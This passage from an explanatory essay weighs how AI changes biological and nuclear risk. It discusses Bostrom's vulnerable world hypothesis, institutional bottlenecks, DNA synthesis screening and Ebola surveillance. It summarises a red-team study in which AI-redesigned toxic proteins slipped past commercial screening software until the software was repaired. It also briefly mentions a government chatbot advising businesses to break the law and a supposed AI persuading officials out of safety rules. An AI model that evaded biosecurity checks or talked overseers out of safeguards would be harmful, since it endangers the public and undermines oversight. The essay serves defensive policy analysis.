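This evidence supports a rise in r, but we can't tell from it how large the rise is, because none of these tests measures whether anyone would make the attempt or succeed. It also gives little reason to think the risk was zero before. One reader who replied to the Forum essay guessed that a state with a modest budget could have built a world-ending pathogen decades ago, and that none did because no state wanted one. If so, AI is making an existing ability available to more people.

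### Whether better defences change the sum

According to the Forum essay, it does not matter whether attack or defence has the advantage in biology, because humanity has almost no ability to make an extinction-level pathogen today, so any ability is an increase. This is right about whether the danger exists, but r also depends on what happens after somebody attempts an attack, and better defences can lower r.

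Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody makes and releases such a pathogen, and that a released pathogen has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past every defence. The yearly risk is then 0.1%. If AI triples the chance of a release and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 0.3%. If AI also helps to build detectors, air-cleaning systems and faster vaccines that cut the chance of getting past every defence to 1 in 50, the risk falls to 0.06%, lower than at the start.

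Ord is enthusiastic about two defences of this kind. One is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. The other is cleaner indoor air, through better filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Both would work against a wide range of pathogens, including engineered ones, without requiring people to change their behaviour much. Ord also believes that research on these defences does not help attackers, which would make it an exception to the claim that all biological progress is dangerous.

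As with other protective tools, somebody has to pay for the equipment and install it. Many people in biosecurity expected the Covid-19 pandemic to cause at least a brief panic about preparedness, followed by neglect, but according to Ord, spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing from the start in Britain and worse in the United States. In the numbers above, AI raises the first chance automatically and lowers the second only if people act. The essay's warning about lost time is strongest here, because a century of discoveries in ten years would leave governments very little time to respond to each one.

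### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The essay's most radical claim is that AI could speed up biology without adding to the danger only if it had complete control over what people do with the knowledge. As long as humans are in charge, some of them can misuse what they learn, and an AI that could reliably stop them would be in charge instead. The essay describes a compromise, in which a government controls the AI and the AI controls everyone else, as close to totalitarian even when the government is elected.

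This dilemma is older than the current debate about AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion using glass, metal and a battery. He considers it lucky that real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make.

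His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need every country to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, or something equally bad or worse. This is a lower bar than Ord's existential catastrophe.

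In one of Bostrom's examples, five moderately skilled people, working for a year, could make a biological agent that would kill billions after a single release. He thinks that civilisation in that situation would probably last only a few years. He suggests that persuading half of the would-be destroyers to change their minds might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%, because in the worst cases one is enough.

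Bostrom's general remedy is preventive policing combined with much stronger global governance. He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. It would take years to build, so a government that waited until it saw the black ball might be too late. He does not recommend building it. He calls the hypothesis an open question, says that such a system could help despots, and leaves the overall judgement to others.

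In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied that he had not seen data showing that small groups were becoming more destructive. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. Past trends cannot rule out a single new invention that breaks them, which is what Bostrom worries about. But people who propose watching everyone on Earth should offer more evidence than the possibility of such an invention. Hanson also objected that Bostrom looked harder for new benefits of stronger governance than for new dangers.

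*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* focuses on the harm surveillance would do. Even a well-run, democratic system would discourage unusual ideas, because people think less freely when they are watched. Once the cameras were in place, governments would be tempted to use them against ordinary crime and then against protest. A seemingly perfect system could also make people careless about other precautions, and a destructive person would have a strong reason to get a job running it.

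False alarms are another difficulty. If one person in a million is dangerous, which is Bostrom's rough estimate for those whom no punishment would deter, there are 8,000 such people in a world of 8 billion. A system that caught all of them with a false alarm rate of only 0.1% would also flag 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each real threat. Bostrom thinks the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter after terrorists had destroyed several cities. The false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01% to reach even that ratio.

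In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes two additions to Bostrom's plan. He wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance so that society can avoid the dangerous ones instead of discovering them by chance. He also wants governments to limit totalitarianism, because he suspects that it helps create the people who would destroy the world. He illustrates the second idea mainly with a character from a science-fiction novel, so it is more a suggestion than a finding. But if he is right, total surveillance could help create some of the people it is meant to catch.

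Narrower controls can also reduce the danger considerably, as Bostrom accepts. He suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biology, and leaving DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored suppliers. A policy can be worth having without reducing r to zero, though the Forum essay dismisses these controls because they would not. Nuclear weapons are the best precedent. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had them and no terrorist group was known to have acquired one, even though nobody was monitoring every physicist. Controls on scarce material were a large part of the reason. Such controls work less well in biology, where materials are common, and would fail completely against Bostrom's bomb made of glass and batteries.

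Policing individuals would do little to prevent nuclear war, however, because the states that own the weapons would also run the police. Bostrom worries that a technology might reward whichever state attacks first, as AI might if it made missile submarines easy to find. He thinks only effective global governance could reliably prevent this, and observes that decades of effort during the Cold War produced only limited disarmament even though everyone understood the threat. An aligned superintelligence might draft a better treaty than any diplomat, but nuclear-armed governments would still have to agree to it unless the AI could force them to give up their weapons.

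## The case that institutions, not AI, set the limit

In arms control and some other areas, AI can make people safer only if governments act. Some researchers think institutions will determine how much safer the world becomes, however capable AI gets.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on how fast AI improves. They still call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They reject two more familiar views. One, held by many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics, is that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. The other, at the opposite extreme, is that existing laws, professions and procedures are fixed and AI should fit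 around them.

The main example is medicine. An optimist might predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic might answer that clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic that trials are the obstacle, but they want to go further and ask whether trials could be faster, for example by using more computer simulation, and what regulators would have to change. They think institutions set the limit, but that people can change it.

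### Why adoption is slow

Much of the reasoning comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building products and from adoption, when people change how they work to use those products. A company can release a model worldwide in a day, but each organisation then has to learn what to do with it. Earlier technologies also took time to adopt. For example, productivity statistics showed little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

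Adoption tends to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not let unreliable cars learn from crashes. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Coding assistants, by contrast, became common among software developers within one to four years of their release.

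Most tools for managing biological and nuclear dangers are more like the medical tools than the coding assistants. Health officials will start ignoring an outbreak detector that is usually wrong, and a false accusation could lead a government to stop cooperating with nuclear inspectors.

An attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), which treats production as a chain of tasks. The slowest tasks hold back the benefits of AI, but an attacker may need to break only one link, for instance by hacking a virology laboratory. So if institutions do set the limit on defence, that is a reason to worry more about AI.

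Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In biology, they propose better screening of DNA orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in both. They prefer this to restricting AI models, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. But resilience needs new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, and they admit that the American government is not known for doing these things well.

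Their evidence on slow adoption also comes from civilian life, and the 2025 essay explicitly excludes military AI. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes armed forces adopting AI at "a full sprint", because moving first gives an advantage over rivals and secrecy keeps critics out. Nuclear forces might therefore change faster than the agencies that monitor them.

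### What institutions lack

Governance capacity has several parts, and AI can supply some of them more easily than others.

The IAEA has legal authority to inspect civilian nuclear material in most of the world. No international body has comparable authority over biological laboratories, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Only governments can grant that authority.

Access means being able to reach the building, the sample or the data. Authority does not guarantee it, as the IAEA has found in Iran since June 2025. AI might make up for some, but not all, of the lost access by getting more information from satellite images or trade records.

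AI should help most directly with shortages of money and staff, because much of an agency's work is reading, translating, comparing and writing. The four people who supported the Biological Weapons Convention in 2023 could have used AI to go through far more documents than they had time to read. The IAEA, which is short of money, could use savings on desk work to pay for more inspections.

Political will is the willingness to use all of these and accept the consequences. It often determines the rest, because governments that want an agreement to work will usually fund it, admit its inspectors and act on what they find. The recent cuts to American arms control offices were a political decision, and better software would not reverse them.

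If the IAEA had an unlimited number of free analysts, they would change very little in Iran. They might make a real difference at the 1,300 or so sites that inspectors can already visit, by checking more records and footage between visits.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose that a process takes 100 days, and that 20 of them go on analysis. If AI makes the analysis 20 times faster, it takes one day instead of 20, and the whole process takes 81 days. If the analysis takes no time at all, the process still takes 80 days, so it runs only 1.25 times faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper about AI in hardware design, uses the same proportions to illustrate a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law:

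speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI can affect a share f of the time a process originally took, and makes that share s times faster, the whole process can't speed up by more than a factor of 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes. That limit is 1.25 when f is 20%, 5 when f is 80%, and 20 when f is 95%. Much of the disagreement about AI and institutions is therefore about how large f is.

Outbreak records give some idea of how long each stage of a response takes. Several countries now measure themselves against the 7-1-7 target, which is to detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one, and complete the early response within seven. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, a study of five countries, found medians of six days for detection, zero for notification and eight for the response. Medians don't strictly add up, but these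 suggest a typical delay of about 14 days. If AI eliminated the detection delay, the process would still take about eight days, which is 1.75 times as fast.

AI probably can't eliminate the whole six-day detection delay. In Cambodia, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* traced 62% of the bottlenecks to detection, and the major causes included patients who sought care late and private health workers who knew too little about what to report. Software that reads clinic reports can't detect a sick person who stays at home. If AI saved two of the six days, the whole process would take 12 days instead of 14, making it about 1.17 times as fast.

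The slowest step also varies by type of disease. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of 1,435 events in Thailand, found that half met all three targets. Notification was on time least often, in 73% of events, compared with 85% for detection and 83% for response. Notification mostly involves forms and messages, so AI might speed it up considerably. For dangerous communicable diseases, however, notification was on time in 95% of cases and detection in only 71%.

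The same arithmetic applies to developing a countermeasure, which takes much longer. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) considers maximum speed-ups of about 100 times for mental work and 25 times for physical work. The table applies these speed-ups to a hypothetical vaccine project that takes 100 months.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI | With AI, and trials that take half as long |
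|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and design | 10 months | 0.1 months | 0.1 months |
| Laboratory work | 30 months | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |
| Trials and approval | 60 months | 60 months | 30 months |
| Total | 100 months | 61.3 months | 31.3 months |

Even these large speed-ups would make the project only about 1.6 times faster. Infinitely fast AI could then save only 1.3 more months, while halving the time for trials and approval would save 30 months. In this example, better AI makes reforming that process more valuable, which is why Kapoor and colleagues want people to study the trials.

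The formula assumes that each step waits for the one before, but *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that real work doesn't happen that way. For example, a vaccine manufacturer can start making doses before the trials end. A small gain in speed can also prevent a lot of harm when the danger is growing exponentially. If cases double every four days, completing the response on day 12 instead of day 14, a speed-up of 1.17, means about 30% fewer cases by the time it is complete.

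### Work that agencies cannot staff

Amdahl's law describes how fast an organisation can finish a fixed amount of work, but an understaffed agency may care more about how much work it can do in a given time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to work done with AI, mentions this as a counterpoint. AI agents may not finish a difficult job much sooner, because a person still has to think through the unfamiliar parts, but they can handle many more routine jobs in the same time. An agency that now reads one report in ten could read all of them, even if each investigation still took a month.

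Agencies would have to use AI tools before the tools could help them. *AI as Normal Technology* describes government as often too cautious about AI, though it also mentions a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption and often don't wait for their institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

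Informal use like this could help with some of the delays found in Cambodia. A doctor who describes an unusual fever to a chatbot might learn that it could be a rare disease that the authorities need to know about. Chatbots help much less with legal authority or access. An official can use one to write a better request for an inspection, but the other government can still refuse.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI will replace bureaucracy at all. Their *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) compares large language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also organise relationships between people. On this view, an agency that adopts AI changes how its people work together but still needs them. That seems right for decisions that somebody has to answer for, but it is less convincing for the routine reading of documents that would often go unread otherwise.

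### Agreements that become possible

Political will also depends partly on technology. A government may refuse an agreement because it expects others to cheat without being caught, and better monitoring could change its decision.

Suppose a government values an arms control agreement at 10 points. It thinks its rival has a 30% chance of cheating, and it would lose 100 points if the cheating went undetected. If monitoring catches half of all cheating in time, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 points, so the government refuses to sign. If AI raises the detection rate to 80%, the expected loss falls to 6 points, and signing becomes worthwhile without any change in the rival's intentions or either side's goodwill. The rival may also be less tempted to cheat when it expects to be caught.

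Better monitoring is the best reply to the claim that AI can't supply political will, but it helps only with governments that refuse agreements because monitoring is poor. A government that wants to cheat would prefer poor monitoring, and one that fears exposing its military secrets may object more strongly as monitoring improves. The technology also has to be combined with a great deal of diplomacy. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that controlling the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an agency, decades of negotiation and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is hard to make.

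### Capabilities that need no agreement

Some protections work without the cooperation of rivals. If AI helped one country develop a vaccine against a broad family of viruses, that country could vaccinate its population whether or not other countries complied with the Biological Weapons Convention. The country would still depend on its own institutions, but a government can reform its own regulator more easily than it can persuade a rival to comply.

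No defense protects a city from a nuclear explosion the way a vaccine protects people from a disease, and a missile shield that seemed likely to work could alarm rivals into building more missiles. This reply to the institutional argument is therefore much stronger for biology than for nuclear weapons.

The AI Futures Project goes further and expects superintelligence to overcome institutional obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar claim, that very capable systems could adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems, and judges current evidence on the speed of adoption to be mixed. Slow gains so far don't rule out faster gains later, because electricity also had slow gains at first. However, some red tape exists to stop unsafe drugs or dangerous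 experiments, and an AI that could talk officials out of any rule could talk them out of those rules too.

### What the views predict

Each side can explain away evidence against it. Someone who believes in AI can say that the next model will solve the problem, and someone who blames institutions can redefine any technical failure as an institutional one. The table therefore states in advance what we should expect to find in six practical cases if better AI is the main thing missing, and what we should expect if institutions set the limit.

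| Case | If better AI is the main thing missing | If institutions set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Most dangerous orders that get through do so because the software fails to recognise them | Most get through because a supplier does not check, or no law makes it check |
| The 2026 Ebola epidemic | Most of the lost time went on analysis and vaccine design | Most of it went on seeking care, reporting, trials, funding and delivery |
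| The ban on biological weapons | AI analysis of open data produces findings that governments accept and act on | Suspicions stay unresolved because nobody can enter the laboratory |
| Civilian nuclear programmes | AI helps inspectors find problems sooner, even where cooperation is poor | AI helps mainly in countries that already let inspectors in |
| Nuclear arsenals | Remote sensing and AI can replace much of what inspectors did on site | Remote sensing helps, but governments will not rely on it without an agreement |
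| Agreement between rivals | Cheaper, less intrusive checks lead governments to accept limits they once refused | Talks fail over conflicting interests even when checks are good enough |

The answers may differ across the six cases. The strongest evidence against the institutional view would be large gains from AI where authority, access and political will had not improved. The view would be best supported if capable tools already existed but agencies either didn't use them or used them without changing the outcome.

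The other two views are harder to test. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the claim that one would end the danger can't be disproved yet. But if it is right, stronger models should start to shorten trials, negotiations and other steps that now depend on people, as well as work done at a computer. If the other view is right and AI brings the danger forward, dangerous capabilities should reach people who might misuse them before defenders have installed protections. Screening of DNA orders is a good place to check this, because AI is improving both the methods for evading screening and the software for detecting them.

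## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A dangerous gene stored only as a computer file cannot infect anyone until somebody turns it into DNA, often by ordering it from a commercial supplier. Synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, before the DNA is made or shipped. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) call synthesis the key point for intercepting misuse, because almost everything before it can happen on a computer.

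The idea of screening DNA orders is about twenty years old. Scientists made poliovirus from chemical ingredients in 2002, and in 2006 somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not checked the order properly. Several large suppliers then began screening voluntarily and formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on common standards.

### How suppliers check an order

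A supplier's software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other regulated material. It checks both the DNA and the protein the DNA would encode, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, a review of current practice. If the match is close enough, the software flags the order and a person reviews it.

The supplier also checks whether the customer's institution exists, who is placing the order and whether the stated purpose makes sense. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to buy a gene from a regulated virus, so a supplier might approve its order but refuse the same order from another customer.

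A dangerous order that screening misses could help someone make a weapon, while a false alarm delays legitimate research and takes up the reviewer's time. Harmless genes from regulated organisms cause many of the false alarms.

### How researchers repaired the software

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025) found that screening software often failed to recognise dangerous proteins that AI design tools had altered. The Microsoft-led study also helped to fix this weakness.

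Researchers ran more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins through four commercial screening systems, according to *Study*, a German news report from heise online. Thousands passed undetected. After the developers updated their software, it caught 97% of the most dangerous variants, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful.

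The repair took ten months. In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the project's leader, Eric Horvitz, says the team borrowed methods from emergency response in cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw tell the people who can fix it before telling the public. Some members played the attacker while others improved the detection, and they repeated this until they had an update to send to DNA suppliers around the world. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists contributors from two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and from several developers of screening software. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, also took part.

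Many of the same people gave the updated tools a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), using 5,505 sequences that the software should flag and 1,036 that it should let through. Two of the four tools did well without further changes. One of the others missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. They also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins suggesting that current AI tools may not be able to alter a protein enough to evade the updated software and still have it work.

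This is good evidence that defenders can keep up with AI for now. It would be stronger if it came from outsiders, since several of the researchers work for companies that sell screening software or DNA. The researchers also warn that the present method will fail if design tools improve enough.

### From matching sequences to predicting function

Existing software mostly flags DNA orders that resemble known threats, so it could miss DNA for a protein that acts like a known toxin but looks very different. Function-based screening, which OpenAI's partner Fourth Eon is developing, assesses what the protein would do.

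Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond sequence similarity*, explain why AI might be able to predict a protein's function from its sequence. Even a small protein of 75 amino acids has far more possible sequences than there are atoms in the observable universe. Hardly any of these sequences do anything useful or harmful, because a working protein must fold into a suitable shape and fit whatever it acts on. Fewer than one in 100 billion may perform even a simple binding task. These requirements create patterns in the sequences of working proteins that an AI model can learn.

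A supplier also only needs to know whether it can confidently rule out a particular harmful function, not everything a protein does. Abel and colleagues therefore suggest starting with small specialist models, each trained to recognise one well-understood kind of toxin. The model would clear the order, flag it as probably dangerous, or mark it as uncertain. A person would review any order the model did not clear.

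Using many such models creates a problem with false alarms. Suppose that each one wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless orders. A supplier with 10,000 harmless orders and one model would have about 10 false alarms to review. With 50 models that make their mistakes independently, it would have about 490, because

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

Abel and colleagues hope that a broader model, or a group of models that share their evidence, could eventually avoid this.

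The predictions are still uncertain. Most of the data come from natural proteins and their close relatives, so developers don't know how well a model will do on a protein unlike anything in nature. Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, tested three leading prediction tools on 13 well-known cases in which a viral protein attaches to a human one. The tools missed about 30% to 50% of them. Two of the three missed the attachment that lets the Covid-19 virus enter human cells.

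This test is weaker evidence against function-based screening than it might seem, because the tools were built for general research, while Abel and colleagues want models trained for much narrower questions. But it shows why a confident prediction is not enough. Whether a protein is harmful can depend on the cell it comes into contact with and how the immune system reacts, and only laboratory experiments can determine that.

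Nobody could run such experiments on every order. Laboratories could instead measure what selected proteins do, and developers could check their models against the results. But a list of the changes that leave a toxin working would also help an attacker. Abel and colleagues propose starting with toxins already described in detail, using harmless substitutes where possible, and giving suppliers the finished model without the data behind it. According to Wittmann and colleagues, no screening tool that predicts function was ready for routine use as of July 2026.

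NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's early demonstration of a hidden mark that an AI tool can put into the proteins it designs without making them work less well. Suppliers could look for the mark, but it wouldn't help them identify designs from tools that don't add one, and an attacker would choose such a tool.

### Why coverage matters as well as accuracy

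Even perfect software can't stop an order that nobody screens. If suppliers screen a share c of dangerous orders, and the software catches a share d of those, the share stopped is

c × d

The table uses the 97% from the Science study and an invented coverage figure of 80%.

| | Orders screened | Dangerous orders caught when screened | Dangerous orders stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 97% | 77.6% |
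| Perfect detection | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Full coverage | 100% | 97% | 97% |

At the starting point, 22.4 of every 100 dangerous orders get through. Twenty of these go to suppliers that don't screen, and the other 2.4 get past the screening software. Extending the current software to every supplier would stop 19.4 more orders per 100, compared with 2.4 more from perfecting the software where it is already used.

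The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that attackers choose suppliers at random. If half of them sought out and found a supplier that didn't screen, the share stopped would fall from 77.6% to 38.8%. They couldn't do this if every supplier screened orders.

Gaps in coverage are the bigger problem while the screening software works, but better AI for attackers could change that. Suppose new design tools cut the software's detection rate from 97% to 50%. With 80% coverage, screening would then stop only 40% of dangerous orders. Full coverage would raise this to 50%, while restoring the 97% detection rate without expanding coverage would raise it to 77.6%.

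Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of orders that suppliers screen. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites IBBIS data showing that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. That is less than 10% of suppliers, but the share of orders screened is probably much higher. Mehta and Hopkins report that major suppliers commonly screened by 2024, while smaller ones were inconsistent, and some companies may screen without advertising it. However, researchers interviewed in 15 African countries described little or no screening by the suppliers they used.

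A company that skips screening can charge less and deliver sooner, so careful suppliers pay for protection that everyone shares. IBBIS helps suppliers that have no biosecurity experts of their own by offering free screening software, the Common Mechanism, and AI could make reviewing flagged orders cheaper. But a supplier that gains customers by not screening orders has little reason to use either.

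### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, no country appears to have a law in force that makes every DNA supplier screen its orders. The United States comes closest, but its national rules work through research funding. Under a policy the White House issued on 5 November, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

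To qualify, a supplier must screen all but the shortest orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines will have to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

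This is considerably stricter than the 2024 framework it replaces, which let suppliers choose their own screening software (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025) and largely relied on them to attest to their own compliance. NIST will now test both the software and the suppliers by trying to evade their screening, but only if it has the funding.

The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded buyers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to privately funded buyers does not have to change its practices.

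California has gone further with a law signed on 30 September. Suppliers that make DNA in the state or sell it to customers there must screen regardless of who the customer is, and the state can seek penalties of up to $5,000 a day. The law would probably take effect on 1 January 2027, as most Californian laws do so on the 1 January after they are signed. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), ties suppliers to the September 2024 version of the federal framework and excludes later revisions unless the legislature adopts them. The federal government replaced that framework five weeks after the governor signed the law, so a supplier in California may have to meet both the old standard and the new one.

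A Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and require audits and realistic tests, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists a related House bill, introduced in August, as still in committee. The next table shows the position elsewhere. It is based mainly on Mehta and Hopkins, with later or local details from Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* and PolicyRisk's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers* (2026).

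| Place | Position |
|---|---|
| New York | The state Assembly passed a screening bill in March 2026 and sent it to the Senate |
| European Union | A proposed law would cover all suppliers, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. Ministers first debated it in June 2026, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027 |
| New Zealand | A bill that includes mandatory screening has stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms |
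| United Kingdom | The government published guidance in 2024, but following it is voluntary |
| China and India | Neither has a national screening policy, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI say that they screen |

American screening rules can affect orders in other countries. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that requiring every company that sells there to screen orders could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That depends on Congress extending the requirement to orders from private buyers, and on foreign suppliers applying the same checks to customers in their own countries.

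The dates support the view that institutions are the limiting factor. Researchers and companies repaired the screening software in ten months. President Trump ordered a new screening policy in May 2025 and gave officials 90 days to produce it, but the White House took 18 months to issue it, and it will not take full effect until October 2027. Suppliers can't be blamed for all the delay, since major American companies have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market.

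### Whether response matters more

Feldman and Feldman think defenders rely too much on keeping dangerous designs out of attackers' hands. Part of their argument would hold even if the prediction tools were perfect, because a government or a well-funded group could run its own AI models and make its own DNA without placing an order that a supplier could screen. They want more investment in responding quickly: AI that designs treatments, laboratories that can test them rapidly, and factories that can switch to emergency production within days.

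Some supporters of screening share part of this view. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the American policy, quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins. She considers screening necessary but points out that people can alter DNA without ordering it. She wants more resources for vaccines and hospitals, which, unlike screening, would also help in a natural pandemic.

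Zakaria and colleagues answer that no single safeguard has to be perfect. They compare the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If the software misses a dangerous order, the customer check or a laboratory's own safety staff may still catch it.

The effects of screening and response also multiply. If 100 attempted attacks all needed DNA from a supplier, and a fast response would prevent half the harm from any attack that went ahead, response alone would leave the harm of 50 attacks. Screening alone, if it stopped 77.6% of the attempts, would leave the harm of 22.4, and the two together would leave 11.2. The combined figure is somewhat optimistic, because an attacker skilled enough to get past screening might also design something harder to treat.

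Feldman and Feldman are right that screening will not stop a determined state. It is more useful against individuals and small groups, who depend more on commercial suppliers and are most likely to gain new abilities from AI. A response also starts only after people have been exposed, so the strong case for spending more on response does not justify less screening. Zakaria and colleagues cite cost-benefit studies in Britain and the EU which found that doing nothing would probably cost much more than screening.

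### What evidence would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from realistic test orders placed by people who don't sell screening software. NIST's planned tests could provide it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's targets, which could be used to judge the results. By 2030, the organisation wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Regulators would also need to measure the share of orders screened, because counting companies gives a tiny supplier the same weight as BGI.

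If most of the test orders that got through went to suppliers that didn't check, governments should concentrate on getting more suppliers to screen orders. Better AI would be more urgent if most of them got past up-to-date software at careful suppliers. Secure laboratories could help settle which is needed by using harmless proteins to test whether each new generation of design tools can produce something that both works and escapes detection. If the tools repeatedly could, matching sequences would no longer be enough.

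It will be harder to show how many attacks screening prevents. Reports of flagged orders would reveal some attempts, but not the people who gave up because they expected a supplier to check. Some of the best evidence may also have to stay secret. Sentinel Bio wants it to be hard for an attacker to tell which suppliers would let an order through, so regulators may be able to publish the overall results but not the names of the companies that failed.

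## Early warning and vaccines in the 2026 Ebola epidemic

Feldman and Feldman would put a fast response ahead of screening, but a response can't begin until somebody notices the outbreak. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ebola probably spread for more than two months in early 2026 before anyone identified it. By 2 December, the country had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths, according to the World Health Organization notice *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The Bundibugyo virus is a rare relative of the virus that causes most Ebola outbreaks, and it had no approved vaccine or treatment.

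Health officials in the region were already using software that searches for signs of outbreaks, and vaccine developers elsewhere were using AI to design vaccines. The epidemic is therefore a chance to see which delays these tools can shorten and which have other causes.

### How AI helps find outbreaks

Health ministries have traditionally found outbreaks by collecting clinics' case counts for each disease and looking for an unusual rise. This works poorly for a disease that nobody has diagnosed. Event-based surveillance instead uses news stories, official notices and local reports of strange illness, such as several unexplained deaths in one village.

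Much of this work is reading, which AI does well. A language model can translate reports from many languages, discard irrelevant articles, such as one about "election fever", pull out the place, symptoms and number of deaths, and group reports of the same event. A person then decides what to investigate. The Biothreats Emergence, Analysis and Communications Network (BEACON), based at Boston University, uses AI in event-based surveillance and makes its reports public.

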